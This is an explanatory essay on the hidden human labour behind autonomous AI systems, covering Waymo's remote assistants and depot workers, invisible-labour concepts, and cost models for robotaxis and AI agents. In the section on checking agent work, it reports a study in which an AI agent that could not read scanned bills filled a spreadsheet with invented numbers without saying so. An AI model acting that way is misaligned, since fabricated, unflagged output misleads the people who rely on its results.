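# Counting the Human Labour Behind Autonomous AI Systems

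## The people who keep an automated system working

An autonomous AI system, such as a self-driving taxi, a customer service chatbot or software that reads X-rays, performs a task without a person directing each step. People still label the data these systems learn from, monitor them, respond when they request help, correct their mistakes and maintain their hardware. Cost accountants count part of this labour as a cost of running a system, and sociologists have studied the part that tends to go uncounted, so a full count has to draw on both.

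### One taxi ride

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Passengers can complete a trip without seeing a worker.

The labour behind that ride starts long before it. Annotators have labelled images of roads. Graham (2024) argues in *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* that autonomous vehicles could not be on public roads unless people had taught the software to tell a traffic light from a street sign. Test drivers have taken cars out to try new features. Technicians have checked the sensors, which Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) compares to pre-flight checks on an aircraft, and dispatchers have decided how many cars to send out.

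During the ride, the car may stop at a blocked road and send a request to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who respond to specific requests with advice that the car's software can use or reject. They do not drive the car. Passengers can tap a button to ask another agent questions. After a collision, a specially trained team talks to the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

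Some of the helpers do not work for Waymo. A car cannot leave while a door is ajar, and Euronews (2026) reports a trial in Atlanta that alerts nearby DoorDash delivery couriers to come and shut it. Gig workers can earn up to $24 for closing a door, according to Gioino's *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (2026). Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that during the response to a shooting, a police officer had to climb into a Waymo and drive it into a parking garage. By Waymo's timing, the episode lasted under three minutes.

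The car then returns to a depot. King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, lists the work there as parking, charging, repairs, cleaning and data collection. Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, found former ride-hailing drivers among the people doing it. The most direct testimony comes from one anonymous contractor, whom Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed for a local outlet that openly dislikes Waymo. That interview is weak evidence by itself, but Transdev's San Francisco job advertisement, *L1*, lists much the same duties, and AV Club's *Read This* (2026) names Transdev as the contractor running the depot.

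A human taxi driver does many of these jobs without anyone writing them down. "It's easy to forget about all the other pieces," the researcher Leah Kaplan says of the work drivers do besides driving, in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025). In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston used government occupation data, interviews, archives and their own observation of taxi services to trace where that work goes. They found that some of the driver's tasks are spread across several roles ("distributing"), others are combined in one new or larger job ("consolidating"), and some new roles exist only to support the machine ("scaffolding"). Annotation is an example of scaffolding, since a conventional taxi firm has no use for it.

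### Sorting the work

Very different systems rely on the same kinds of labour. The last column of the table marks safety work, meaning work that prevents, detects or corrects harm from the system.

| Kind of work | In a driverless taxi service | In other systems | Safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Labelling pedestrians and signs in road images | Writing model answers for a chatbot and ranking its replies | When the labels serve to find dangerous errors |
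| Testing | Driving new software on planned trips | Trying to get harmful answers out of a chatbot | Yes |
| Monitoring | Sitting in a car under trial and watching it drive | Reviewing posts that a filter has flagged | Yes |
| Remote assistance | Answering a car that has stopped at a road closure | Advising a delivery robot stuck at a kerb | In dispute |
| Correction | Moving a stranded car | Restoring a post that a filter removed by mistake | When the error could hurt someone |
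| Physical upkeep | Cleaning, charging, tyres, sensors | Repairing a warehouse robot's gripper | For tyres and sensors, yes; for cleaning, seldom |
| Checking by users | Noticing a wrong drop-off point and reporting it | Comparing an AI reading with the scan itself | When the user is the last person who can catch the error |

Automated systems still need people to monitor them, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in 1983. Automation takes over the routine part of a job and leaves people the hard parts, which are watching a complex system and handling unusual events. An article from Bangor University applies this to robotaxi safety drivers, who become supervisors with fewer and fewer chances to practise the skill they are supposed to use in an emergency.

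Remote assistance is hard to classify. The standard definition, from the engineering body SAE, is helping a driverless vehicle continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. On that wording, the assistant provides a service and does not protect anyone. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), which built and tested a prototype control desk for shuttle buses, adds that in a vehicle at this level of automation the assistant is not the fallback if the software fails. The office of US senator Edward Markey, which questioned seven companies in 2026, takes a different view and describes the assistants' role in safe operation as important and poorly understood. The senator's view seems closer to practice for at least part of the job, because someone who confirms whether a road is closed affects where a two-tonne car goes next. A sensible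 count would classify each hour by what the assistant does in it.

Job titles are too broad for that sorting. In the Transdev advertisement, one worker services cars, cleans them, prepares them for test drives and helps in the field. A single shift therefore covers at least three rows of the table, and a payroll that records only the title cannot show how much of it was spent on safety.

### What makes labour invisible

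The idea that some work goes unseen is older than modern AI. In *Invisible Work* (1987), the sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels argued that people ordinarily reserve the word "work" for what they have to do to get paid. That leaves out unpaid work in the home and much of the effort that holds daily life and institutions together. Daniels wanted a wider concept, partly so that the people doing such work would get some respect for it.

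Pay is only one of the signs by which people recognise work. Star and Strauss (1999) wrote in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible." Observers infer work from indicators such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators matter is open to negotiation. The podcast Talking About Organizations sorts Star and Strauss's cases by whether the worker, the product, or both are out of sight. A driverless taxi service has all three kinds. Passengers see a clean seat but not the cleaner. Bystanders see a police officer moving a car but hardly think of it as labour for a taxi company. When a car requests help at a road closure, the passenger sees neither the assistant nor the advice.

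Whether this labour is hidden depends on who is looking. Waymo described its remote team in a 2018 post, and its *Fleet response* (2024) likened the arrangement to phoning a friend. So when a Senate hearing in February 2026 drew attention to assistants in the Philippines, Miller (2026), in *Normalize talking about the human–AV partnership*, objected to treating the matter as a scandal. Senator Markey's office, in *the Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report*, maintains that the public largely did not know these workers existed. Both can be right. The 2018 post names four teams but gives no head count for any of them, so a curious reader could learn that the teams existed but could not work out what they cost.

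Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi coined the term "heteromation". Their *Automation and Heteromation* (2017) defines it as computer-mediated labour that supports technological systems and businesses for little or no pay. Their examples range from self-service checkouts and customer reviews to "microwork", tiny online tasks paid by the piece. Automation was meant to keep people out of the system, whereas heteromation, according to their *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, pushes critical tasks onto the end user. Later writers have used the term more loosely. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, a 2026 journal article, applies it to all the human labour behind AI, which obscures the point about pay. The original definition is more useful for costing because it picks out the hours that a wage bill is likely to miss.

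*Ghost Work* (Gray and Suri, 2019) uses its title phrase for the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems that is hard to see and often deliberately hidden. In an illustrative example, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and software flags the mismatch with his photo on file. A woman in Hyderabad has a few seconds to compare the two pictures before he can pick up his next passenger. The book puts such checks at one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day. In an interview with the journalist Karen Hao, Gray made the sales pitch central to the definition, saying that work sourced and managed through software arguably becomes ghost work when it is sold as involving no humans.

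The terms overlap but have different meanings. A remote assistant paid an ordinary wage is not doing heteromated labour, but may well be doing ghost work if the car is advertised as needing no human help. A passenger who reports a wrong drop-off point through the app is doing heteromated labour, though they probably don't think of it as labour. For the purpose of counting, invisible labour is any work that a system depends on but that is missing from its public description, its accounts or both.

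### How an hour drops out of the count

Labour can disappear from view in four ways, and each needs a different remedy. First, a company can record the labour in its own books but hide it from the public, in which case disclosure is enough. Second, it can book the labour under another heading, such as annotation under research, passenger support under customer service, or sensor checks under maintenance. Each entry may be correct, but no line in the accounts shows what human help costs. Third, another firm may employ the workers. Transdev's cleaners are not in Waymo's head count, and Waymo covers their wages through a contractor's bill. Fourth, the company may pay nothing for the work, as when a passenger reports an error or a city covers an officer's time.

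Closing a car door shows how easily one task can move between these categories. In an ordinary taxi the driver does it and the fare covers it. In a Waymo the passenger usually does it unpaid, and if the passenger forgets, a courier is paid to do it through DoorDash. According to Euronews, the two companies expect future vehicles to shut their own doors, which would eliminate the labour. A count that began with the couriers would show a new cost followed by a saving, but would leave out the years when passengers did the job unpaid.

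### Three measures, and why they disagree

*Labour hours per unit* divides all the human hours behind a service by its output, such as rides or reviewed items. The *staffing ratio* is the number of systems that one worker on duty supports. The *intervention rate* is how often a person steps in, per mile, task or transaction. For example, an invented fleet of 100 taxis gives 2,000 rides over 10,000 miles in one day. Two remote assistants are on duty at all times (48 hours of work) and answer 1,000 requests. Everyone else, from cleaners to passenger support, works 152 hours in total.

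- Staffing ratio: 100 taxis ÷ 2 assistants = 50 taxis per assistant.
- Intervention rate: 1,000 requests ÷ 10,000 miles = one every 10 miles.
- Labour hours per ride: 200 hours ÷ 2,000 rides = 0.1 hours, or six minutes.

Six minutes of labour per trip is a fraction of what a driver would spend, and it is the only one of the three figures that includes the cleaners. The ratio of fifty taxis to one assistant makes the system look almost fully automated, but it leaves out 152 of the 200 hours of labour. The rate of one intervention every ten miles makes the car look barely able to drive, but companies can disagree about what counts as an intervention, for example when the software asks for advice and then rejects it.

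Only labour hours per unit can be converted directly into money, and that figure changes with demand. If the number of rides halves on a quiet day but staffing stays the same, labour per ride doubles to twelve minutes, while the staffing ratio stays at fifty.

### Paying people to wait

Suppose that each request in the invented fleet takes one minute to answer. The two assistants then help for 1,000 of the 2,880 minutes they are on duty, about 35%. The rest is standby time, when workers are paid to be available but are not helping. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) sets out Marx's distinction between a person's capacity to work, which an employer buys for an agreed period, and the work actually done. In this example, timing only the minutes of help would count about a third of the labour the company pays for.

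The company could reduce the desk to one assistant, who would be busy 69% of the time. But whenever two cars needed help at once, one would have to wait in traffic. Standby time allows quick answers, so some of it counts as safety work even though nothing visible happens during it.

Staffing one post around the clock takes roughly four to five full-time employees. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so the post needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time equivalents (FTE), assuming nobody takes a holiday or falls ill. A year has 8,760 hours, and a 40-hour week comes to 2,080 paid hours a year. If leave, sickness and training take up 15% of those, 1,768 remain, and the post needs 4.95 people. Covering a half-hour break in every eight-hour shift raises that to about 5.3. At four to five people per post, the roughly 70 assistants whom Waymo reports on duty at any moment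 imply some 300 to 350 full-time jobs.

Keeping one support desk open takes four or five people, whether the service has ten taxis or fifty. Requests for help also arrive more evenly in larger fleets, so staff can spend less of each shift idle. Operators can therefore reasonably expect support labour per ride to fall as their fleets grow, provided that the cars do not need help more often in new cities.

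Counting human labour helps show what it costs to keep an automated system safe and how much of the job the machine has taken over. If the hours spent catching errors are recorded under customer service or in a contractor's invoice, a manager can cut the safety budget without knowing it. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston report in *Driverless — but not humanless — vehicle systems* that researchers and ride-hailing companies regularly expect the removal of drivers to "zero out" labour costs. But in a 2024 cost model by Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and Helveston, robotaxis would remove more than half of frontline taxi jobs and labour would remain a significant expense, according to Salvador's (2026) summary in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*.

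## Cost models and the labour they leave out

Few operators publish what their autonomous systems cost to run. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores delivery robots by profit, notes that company filings disclose some operating figures but not cost breakdowns. Researchers and consultants instead use cost models, which calculate a yearly total or a cost per unit from assumptions about prices, volumes and staffing. How much human labour a model includes depends on its accounting boundary, the rule for whose hours and costs count.

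### Total cost of ownership and activity-based costing

The research firm Gartner developed total cost of ownership (TCO) in the late 1980s to show companies that a desktop computer cost them far more than its price. The method adds up everything a system costs from purchase to disposal:

TCO = purchase price + years in service × (yearly running cost + support + downtime) + cost of retirement

Total cost of ownership (TCO) models usually cover hardware, software licences, energy, technical staff, training and downtime. Gartner also counted indirect costs, such as the time office workers spend fixing their own computers or helping colleagues with theirs, so TCO included invisible labour from the beginning. But no supplier invoices for those hours, so analysts have to estimate them, and it is easier to leave them out.

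AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, change the mix of costs. A company usually rents the underlying model and pays by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, so there is almost no purchase price. The main costs are inference (the computing that runs a trained model), the software around the agent, and the people who set its rules, monitor it and correct its mistakes.

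Activity-based costing starts from the work people do. Robin Cooper and Robert Kaplan (not the robotaxi researcher Leah Kaplan) developed it in the 1980s for factories whose accountants spread overheads across products by crude measures such as machine hours. A later version needs only two numbers for each activity, the minutes it takes and the cost of a minute:

- Cost per minute = cost of the team ÷ minutes the team has available.
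- Cost of a product = the sum, over all activities, of (number of times × minutes each time × cost per minute).

The invented fleet of 100 taxis described earlier has two remote assistants on duty around the clock, who answer 1,000 one-minute requests a day during 2,000 rides. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, staffing costs $1,440 a day, or 50 cents for each of the 2,880 minutes worked. Answering requests accounts for $500 of that, and standby time accounts for the other $940. An accountant who charges rides only for the time spent answering requests reports 25 cents a ride, and one who includes standby time reports 72 cents.

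A TCO leaves out labour when a cost line is missing, while activity-based costing leaves it out when nobody has timed an activity. Activity-based costing also omits the time workers spend waiting if the accountant charges only for the minutes they are busy.

### Agents that run a company's computers

Goujon (2026), an engineer at IBM in France, estimates the cost of AAM/5C in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*. In this design, AI agents look after the computer systems of a large organisation. They detect faults and other events, choose a response and carry it out under rules that people write. The reference case has 500 software components. Every figure is an assumption or a target, and none comes from a working system.

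The yearly cost is €450,222, of which 60% goes on human governance and 7% on inference. The human governance is done by two full-time employees, who write and audit the rules and cost €135,000 each. A governance platform, which includes logging and simulated attacks, costs €150,000. Inference costs €30,222, for about 1.7 billion tokens at €18 per million.

Against this the model sets the human work that the agents take over:

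- 21,900 small events a year at €15 each, of which agents handle 85%: €279,225.
- 12,775 medium events at €150, of which agents handle 45%: €862,313.
- 1,825 large events at €1,500, of which agents handle 20%: €547,500.

Goujon subtracts two items from the gross saving of €1,689,038. The first is the cost of people reviewing and auditing some of the agents' work, which takes 20% of the saving, or €337,808. The second is the cost of errors. 3% of the agents' actions turn out wrong and cost twice as much as the human work they replaced, which takes a further €101,342. The net saving is €1,249,888, or €2.78 for every euro of yearly cost, compared with a target of €2.50.

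Supervision is human labour that recurs every year, just like governance. Moving it from the savings side to the cost side leaves the yearly surplus at €799,666, but it changes the headline figures:

| | As published | Supervision counted as a cost | The same, with inference 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human governance | €270,000 | €270,000 | €270,000 |
| Supervision of the agents | deducted from savings | €337,808 | €337,808 |
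| Governance platform | €150,000 | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Inference | €30,222 | €30,222 | €2,325 |
| Total yearly cost | €450,222 | €788,030 | €760,133 |
| Human share of the cost | 60% | 77% | 80% |
| Savings per euro of cost | €2.78 | €2.01 | €2.09 |

The design misses its own target if supervision is counted as a cost. At €135,000 a head, the supervision money would pay for another 2.5 full-time employees on top of the two in the published total. Goujon is open about the arrangement and concludes that human labour, not tokens, limits the business case. Either layout works for deciding whether to invest, but supervision belongs with the costs when the question is how much human labour the system needs.

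The last column applies an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, which found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. One year of that decline lowers the published total by only 6%, to €422,325, and raises its human share from 60% to 64%. Even free inference would leave the share at 64%, because the platform and the two salaries would remain. Cheaper computing could still reduce the labour costs indirectly, if the company spent the difference on better models that needed less supervision. The formulas leave out this effect, because they set supervision in the central case at a flat 20% of the saving, whichever model the agents run on.

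Goujon also set one group of assumptions at a time to its pessimistic values. More expensive inference lowers the ratio from 2.78 to 2.42, more governance staff to 2.14, and a more expensive platform to 2.08. Heavier supervision and more errors together lower it to 1.54. With every pessimistic value at once, the ratio is 0.86 and the agents cost more than they save. This ranking partly reflects how wide a range Goujon allowed for each item, but it is a sensible guide to what a pilot project should measure first.

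The published model leaves out construction labour altogether. Somebody has to connect the agents to existing systems, write the catalogue of rules, build a test bench, train the staff and spell out the unwritten rules that current employees follow. No account records that last kind of work until someone tries to automate the job. The model omits construction costs because they vary too much between organisations to support a general figure. That is a fair reason, but every €800,000 spent on construction uses up a year of the surplus.

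The agents save technicians' time, so the organisation's wage bill does not fall if it keeps the same technicians and gives them other tasks. In the central case, the agents pay for themselves in cash only if the organisation turns at least 36% of the net savings into lower spending.

### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

One early model that did include robotaxi labour comes from an MIT paper by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez. According to The Drive's *MIT Paper Tackles the Challenging Economics of Autonomous Taxis*, it puts remote oversight at $211,662 a year, the vehicle at $15,000 and yearly insurance at $9,600, and arrives at a cost of between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile. The oversight figure is the cost of staffing one post for all 8,760 hours of the year at about $24 an hour. That would add about $21,000 a year to the cost of each taxi if the post covered ten taxis, or about $4,200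 if it covered fifty.

According to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019), Nunes and Hernandez estimated that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car. They also estimated that it could compete only if its remote operators earned well below the minimum wage. In 2019 no company ran a large driverless fleet, so any figure for oversight was an assumption. Staffing ratios from systems now in service are a better starting point.

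Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, based their model on the frontline jobs that a service needs. To identify these jobs, they rode in commercial robotaxis, interviewed 27 experts on operations and regulation, and searched archival documents. Nurullaeva also collected data from existing taxi companies for comparison (George Washington University, *Rethinking the Road*, 2024). They produced two cost models with the same structure, one for robotaxis and one for conventional taxis.

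Even with that labour included, robotaxis were cheaper to operate than conventional taxis in the model. Moving rides to robotaxis would eliminate 57% to 76% of frontline jobs, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. The wage bill would therefore fall by a smaller percentage than the number of jobs. If average pay were 25% higher, a figure invented for illustration, the wage bill would be 30% to 54% of the old one, with 24% to 43% of the jobs remaining.

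Costs in the model are highly sensitive to the number of vehicles per worker when that number is low. Because the benefit of scale arrives quickly, cutting more staff saves little beyond a modest fleet size, and Kaplan and colleagues advise firms to weigh each further cut against its effect on passengers and workers. The hours each taxi is in use and the distance it drives in a year matter more for competitiveness. A model can show this without exact staffing data because the result concerns the shape of the cost curve.

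*Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, an earlier study by Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), recorded who performs each function of a taxi service. It explicitly excluded the labour of programming the app and training the driving software, and added that training has serious implications for low-wage workers. A count of frontline jobs likewise excludes annotators, so it works well for studying taxi drivers' employment but covers only part of the human labour behind a ride.

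By contrast, BCG's *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* puts robotaxis' current operating costs above those of taxis and ride-hailing, at more than $8 a kilometre on average in some markets. That is nearly $13 a mile, twice the top of the MIT range. Differences in how busy the cars are, or a wider set of costs in BCG's estimate, could explain much of the gap. One advantage of the academic model is that its authors describe which jobs they counted.

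A cost model can list labour among its inputs but leave it out of its results, as one model of delivery robots does. Kim and colleagues list an operator wage of $24 an hour and a staffing ratio of four robots per operator, but their running costs per delivery include only electricity, compensation to customers, injuries to pedestrians, property damage and repairs. At the listed values, an operator costs $6 per robot per hour. They give 22 minutes as the average time of a real delivery, so supervision would cost about $2.20 per delivery, excluding standby time, compared with the $3.49 delivery fee the customer pays.

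Leaving out operator cost does not change the study's finding that all seven navigation methods lose money. The method that completed the most deliveries on time lost $28.40 per run before any operator cost. The omission would matter later, once better software had removed most of the collisions and a developer used the benchmark to decide whether the robot had become profitable. The method with the most on-time deliveries also needed physical rescue in 20% of its simulated runs. The benchmark includes the damage through a repair formula but leaves out the time of the person who walks over and picks up the robot.

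### Supervision as a ceiling on agents

In software teams, supervision can limit the system before it appears as a cost. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated two-year projects in weekly steps, with human developers and AI agents in eight roles such as writing features, reviewing code and fixing bugs. For each of 432 scenarios, a search procedure looked for the team with the lowest total cost of salaries, tokens and bugs that reach users.

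The cost formula has no term for supervision. Each full-time developer works a 40-hour week, and the hours go to tasks in a fixed order: talking with colleagues, monitoring agents, reviewing design proposals, helping agents that are stuck, and writing code with whatever time remains. Each supervised agent takes 2.5 hours of monitoring a week, so one developer can monitor at most 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16 agents. In some scenarios good documentation shortens monitoring by 34% or 40%, which raises the limit to about 24 or 27 agents. Herbold discards any team above its limit before the simulation starts.

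This method makes it hard to leave out monitoring hours, because the salary covers the whole week. An hour of monitoring is an hour less of coding, and the model includes its cost even if no one labels it as monitoring. At the middle salary of $150,000, each supervised agent uses $9,375 of developer time a year.

The model's weak point is its estimate of 2.5 hours of monitoring. Herbold states that no data exist yet on how long developers need to monitor agents, and chose a modest figure because early evidence suggests that developers seldom interrupt them. The same starting value applies to weak and strong agents, although stronger ones ask for help less often. The model includes no monitoring time for three of the eight roles (refactoring, code review and security audits). If monitoring took five hours a week per agent, the ceiling would fall to eight agents per developer, and at ten hours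 it would fall to four.

Teams with agents were cheaper than human-only teams in 71.6% of the scenarios that allowed a comparison. The share was 98.8% for the most capable agents and 44.4% under pessimistic assumptions about ability and price. Even so, developers cost more than agents in 65% of the cheapest teams. Herbold varied skill, salaries, token prices, project speed and the cost of bugs, but not the basic monitoring time, so the effect of more monitoring on these percentages is unknown.

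In the simulation, developers' work changes when they have capable agents, and they spend 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. This is correction work, but an ordinary payroll would record it as software development.

### How much checking cancels a saving

Leaving a single cost out of a comparison can account for most of an apparent saving. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers for 16 office tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a web page, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. Running an open-source agent cost $2.39 per task with one underlying model and $0.94 with another. The researchers calculated a saving of 90.4% to 96.2%. They note that people may still need to verify the work, but their comparison includes no time for this.

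Suppose the person who checks the agent's work costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute. The saving on each task is $24.79 − $2.39 = $22.40, so 22.4 minutes of checking would cancel it.

That figure supposes that the agent always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds 70% of the time, which is also an assumption, and that a freelancer redoes each failed task at the full price. The expected cost of redoing is 30% of $24.79, or $7.44 per task. The time left for checking falls to about 15 minutes. In general:

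break-even minutes = (success rate × human price − agent price) ÷ checker's cost per minute

| Agent's success rate | Checker costs $30 an hour | $60 an hour | $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.8 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| 70% | 29.9 minutes | 15.0 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 50% | 20.0 minutes | 10.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |

The agent's price hardly matters here. If it fell 13-fold, to 18 cents, the savings would cover about two more minutes of checking at $60 an hour. A higher success rate matters much more, and newer agents do better than the 2025 ones in the study, whose success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% below the freelancers'. A careful client also checks a freelancer's work, so only the extra checking time should count against the agent.

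The number of extra minutes depends on how the agent fails. In one task, Wang and colleagues found that an agent that could not read scanned bills filled a spreadsheet with invented numbers and did not mention it. A quick look at the spreadsheet would not reveal this, so the checker has to open the bills and repeat much of the task. The formula also leaves out failures that checking misses, and the cost of those falls on whoever relies on the result. In Herbold's simulation, the bugs that get through are the largest cost.

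### The oversight ratio

Checking, redoing, monitoring and rule-writing can all be combined into one number. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose scoring personal AI agents by U − λP, where U is the value the agent delivers after its own running costs, P is the burden of human oversight relative to a person doing the job without the agent, and λ is the weight a user gives to that burden. The burden can include how often a person has to step in, how long supervision takes, how difficult the decisions are and how much responsibility the person carries. Human oversight is included only in P, not in the agent's running costs, so no hour is counted twice.

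For costing, a simpler version is enough:

P = human effort with the agent ÷ human effort without it

A P of 0.25 means the agent removes three quarters of the human work, and a P of 1 means it removes none. P has no upper limit, because people can spend longer instructing, checking and repairing than they would have spent doing the job themselves. Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who handed whole tasks to AI tools took 17.7% longer than those who worked without them, a P of about 1.2. However, that result is based on about three of the 48 human workflows, judging by the study's percentages.

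If wages measure effort, the total cost of a task with the agent is the agent's price plus P times the human price, where P is the human effort still needed as a fraction of the effort without the agent. The agent saves money whenever P is below 1 − (agent price ÷ human price). For the $2.39 agent and the $24.79 freelancer, this threshold is 0.90, regardless of how the human work is split between checking and redoing. For an agent at one-thirteenth of that price, it is 0.99. As the agent's price falls towards zero, the threshold approaches 1, and almost any reduction in human effort saves money.

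The published models imply very different values of P. In Goujon's central case, governance, supervision and errors cost €709,150 in total, and the replaced work is valued at €1,689,038, so P is 0.42 if the error costs are mainly for human time. Goujon's optimistic scenario gives 0.23 and the pessimistic one 0.83. The robotaxi model of Kaplan and colleagues gives 0.24 to 0.43 when frontline jobs are used as a proxy for effort. Including annotators on the robotaxi side would raise those values.

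A model can show how costs respond to scale, which assumption matters most, and how much human work would cancel a saving, but not how much human work there is. Goujon's three scenarios use the same number of events and the same handling costs. The range from 0.23 to 0.83 comes entirely from different guesses about governance staff, supervision and errors, and only time records from a running system could narrow it.

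## Staffing figures from systems in service

The companies that run autonomous systems keep the time records that cost models lack. Waymo logs every exchange between a remote assistant and a car, and tracks requests for help by city and time of day to staff each shift. Outsiders see only a few totals, which companies tend to release under pressure from a politician, a newspaper or a law. For driverless vehicles, the fullest set of figures is in a bundle of letters that seven companies sent to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The first is Interiano's (2026) *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

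### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

On 17 February 2026 Waymo published four figures together. About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any moment. The fleet has 3,000 vehicles, which drive more than four million miles and provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Simple division gives the ratios that the company left out:

- Vehicles per assistant: 3,000 ÷ 70 = about 43.
- Assistant hours per week: 70 × 168 = 11,760.
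- Assistant time per ride: 11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 = about 1.8 minutes.
- Miles per assistant hour: 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 = about 340.

Waymo pays for all of that time, including an unknown amount of standby. The company wrote in its letter to the senator that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, after which the assistant returns to a pool to wait for the next car. At $30 an hour, the wage assumed earlier for the invented fleet, 1.8 minutes would cost about 88 cents a ride. The real cost is probably lower, because about half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

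The ratio of 43 vehicles to one assistant overstates the number of cars driving per assistant, since it includes cars that are parked, charging or in the workshop. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,590 of them are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. The figure would be 34 at 10 miles an hour and 17 at 20. These estimates are rough because Waymo does not publish an average speed, but any plausible value brings the ratio well below 43.

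The 70 people include staff who help with driving, the team that handles collisions, and assistants who check whether a car is empty or clean. Waymo does not publish how their hours split between safety work and housekeeping.

The count also leaves out most of the workforce. Waymo told the senator that the number of remote assistants "pales in comparison" with the local jobs it supports through partner firms. It listed test drivers, mechanics, electricians, construction workers, security staff, facilities managers and the people who prepare cars for passengers. Neither this list nor the 70 includes annotators. Waymo was defending itself against the charge that its cars lean on remote help, and the comparison is a fair answer to that charge. It also means that 1.8 minutes is a small part of the human time behind a ride.

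### Seven companies, 14 questions

The letters were replies to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), which wrote on 3 February to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, the shuttle operator May Mobility and the trucking company Aurora. The office sent each company 14 questions, one of which asked how often the vehicles call for help, per mile or per trip, and how often the human input changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to give a rate, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Markey then asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and began work on legislation, Axios reported.

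| Company | What it disclosed about staffing | Its reason for withholding the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 on duty, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | Trade secret, and the raw number is not material to judging the software |
| Tesla | Centres in Austin and Palo Alto, no head count | Trade secrets, given as a general reason |
| Aurora | Centres in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, no head count | Sensitive commercial information, with an offer of a private briefing |
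| May Mobility | A "relatively small number", all in Ann Arbor | Confidential, fast-changing and not comparable between companies |
| Motional | One centre, in Las Vegas | None |
| Nuro | Centres in the United States | Security, privacy and proprietary information |
| Zoox | Several centres in the United States | None |

Waymo's two reasons are in tension. The company argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software performs, but also that competitors could infer its engineering progress from it. Both could be true, since a rival with its own fleet data could interpret the figure, while a newspaper reader might count every request as a failure. Waymo added that its cars settle the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an assistant answers, so there may be far fewer human answers than requests.

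May Mobility's objection is stronger. No standard defines a remote assistance session, and a company whose cars request help early and often would look worse than one whose cars wait until they are stuck. This is a better reason to agree on a definition than to publish nothing in the meantime. In a partial disclosure, Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The company attributes the fall to software improvements, but without the total number of interactions, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff answer fewer requests than before.

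Waymo's staffing figures do set a ceiling on the rate. Suppose that each request which a person answers takes 30 seconds of that person's time:

- If the assistants were busy every minute, they could answer 1.41 million requests a week, one every 2.8 miles.
- If they were busy half the time, they would answer one every 5.7 miles.
- If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would answer one every 28 miles.

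All three are consistent with what Waymo has published. A staffing ratio alone therefore does not show how autonomous the cars are, because a company may employ more staff to answer quickly or fewer to save money.

### Advising and driving

Markey's office had compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, a regulated profession that shares responsibility for a flight with the captain. Waymo rejected the comparison because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its assistants do not watch any particular car. This difference affects staffing, because the number of vehicles one person can monitor depends on attention, while the number one person can serve from a queue depends on how often requests arrive and how long a car can safely wait. Axios described the 70 assistants as "overseeing" 3,000 robotaxis, which would be an alarming workload, but the assistants respond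 to requests and do not monitor the cars.

Tesla is the only one of the seven that lets remote staff drive its cars, and it does so only in rare cases. Staff can take control when a car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla said in its letter that this is a last resort, which avoids waiting for a first responder or field worker to move the car. Waymo has a narrower tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, and it said that nobody had used it outside training. Remote driving replaces a physical rescue, so it could reduce total labour hours while making a service look less autonomous.

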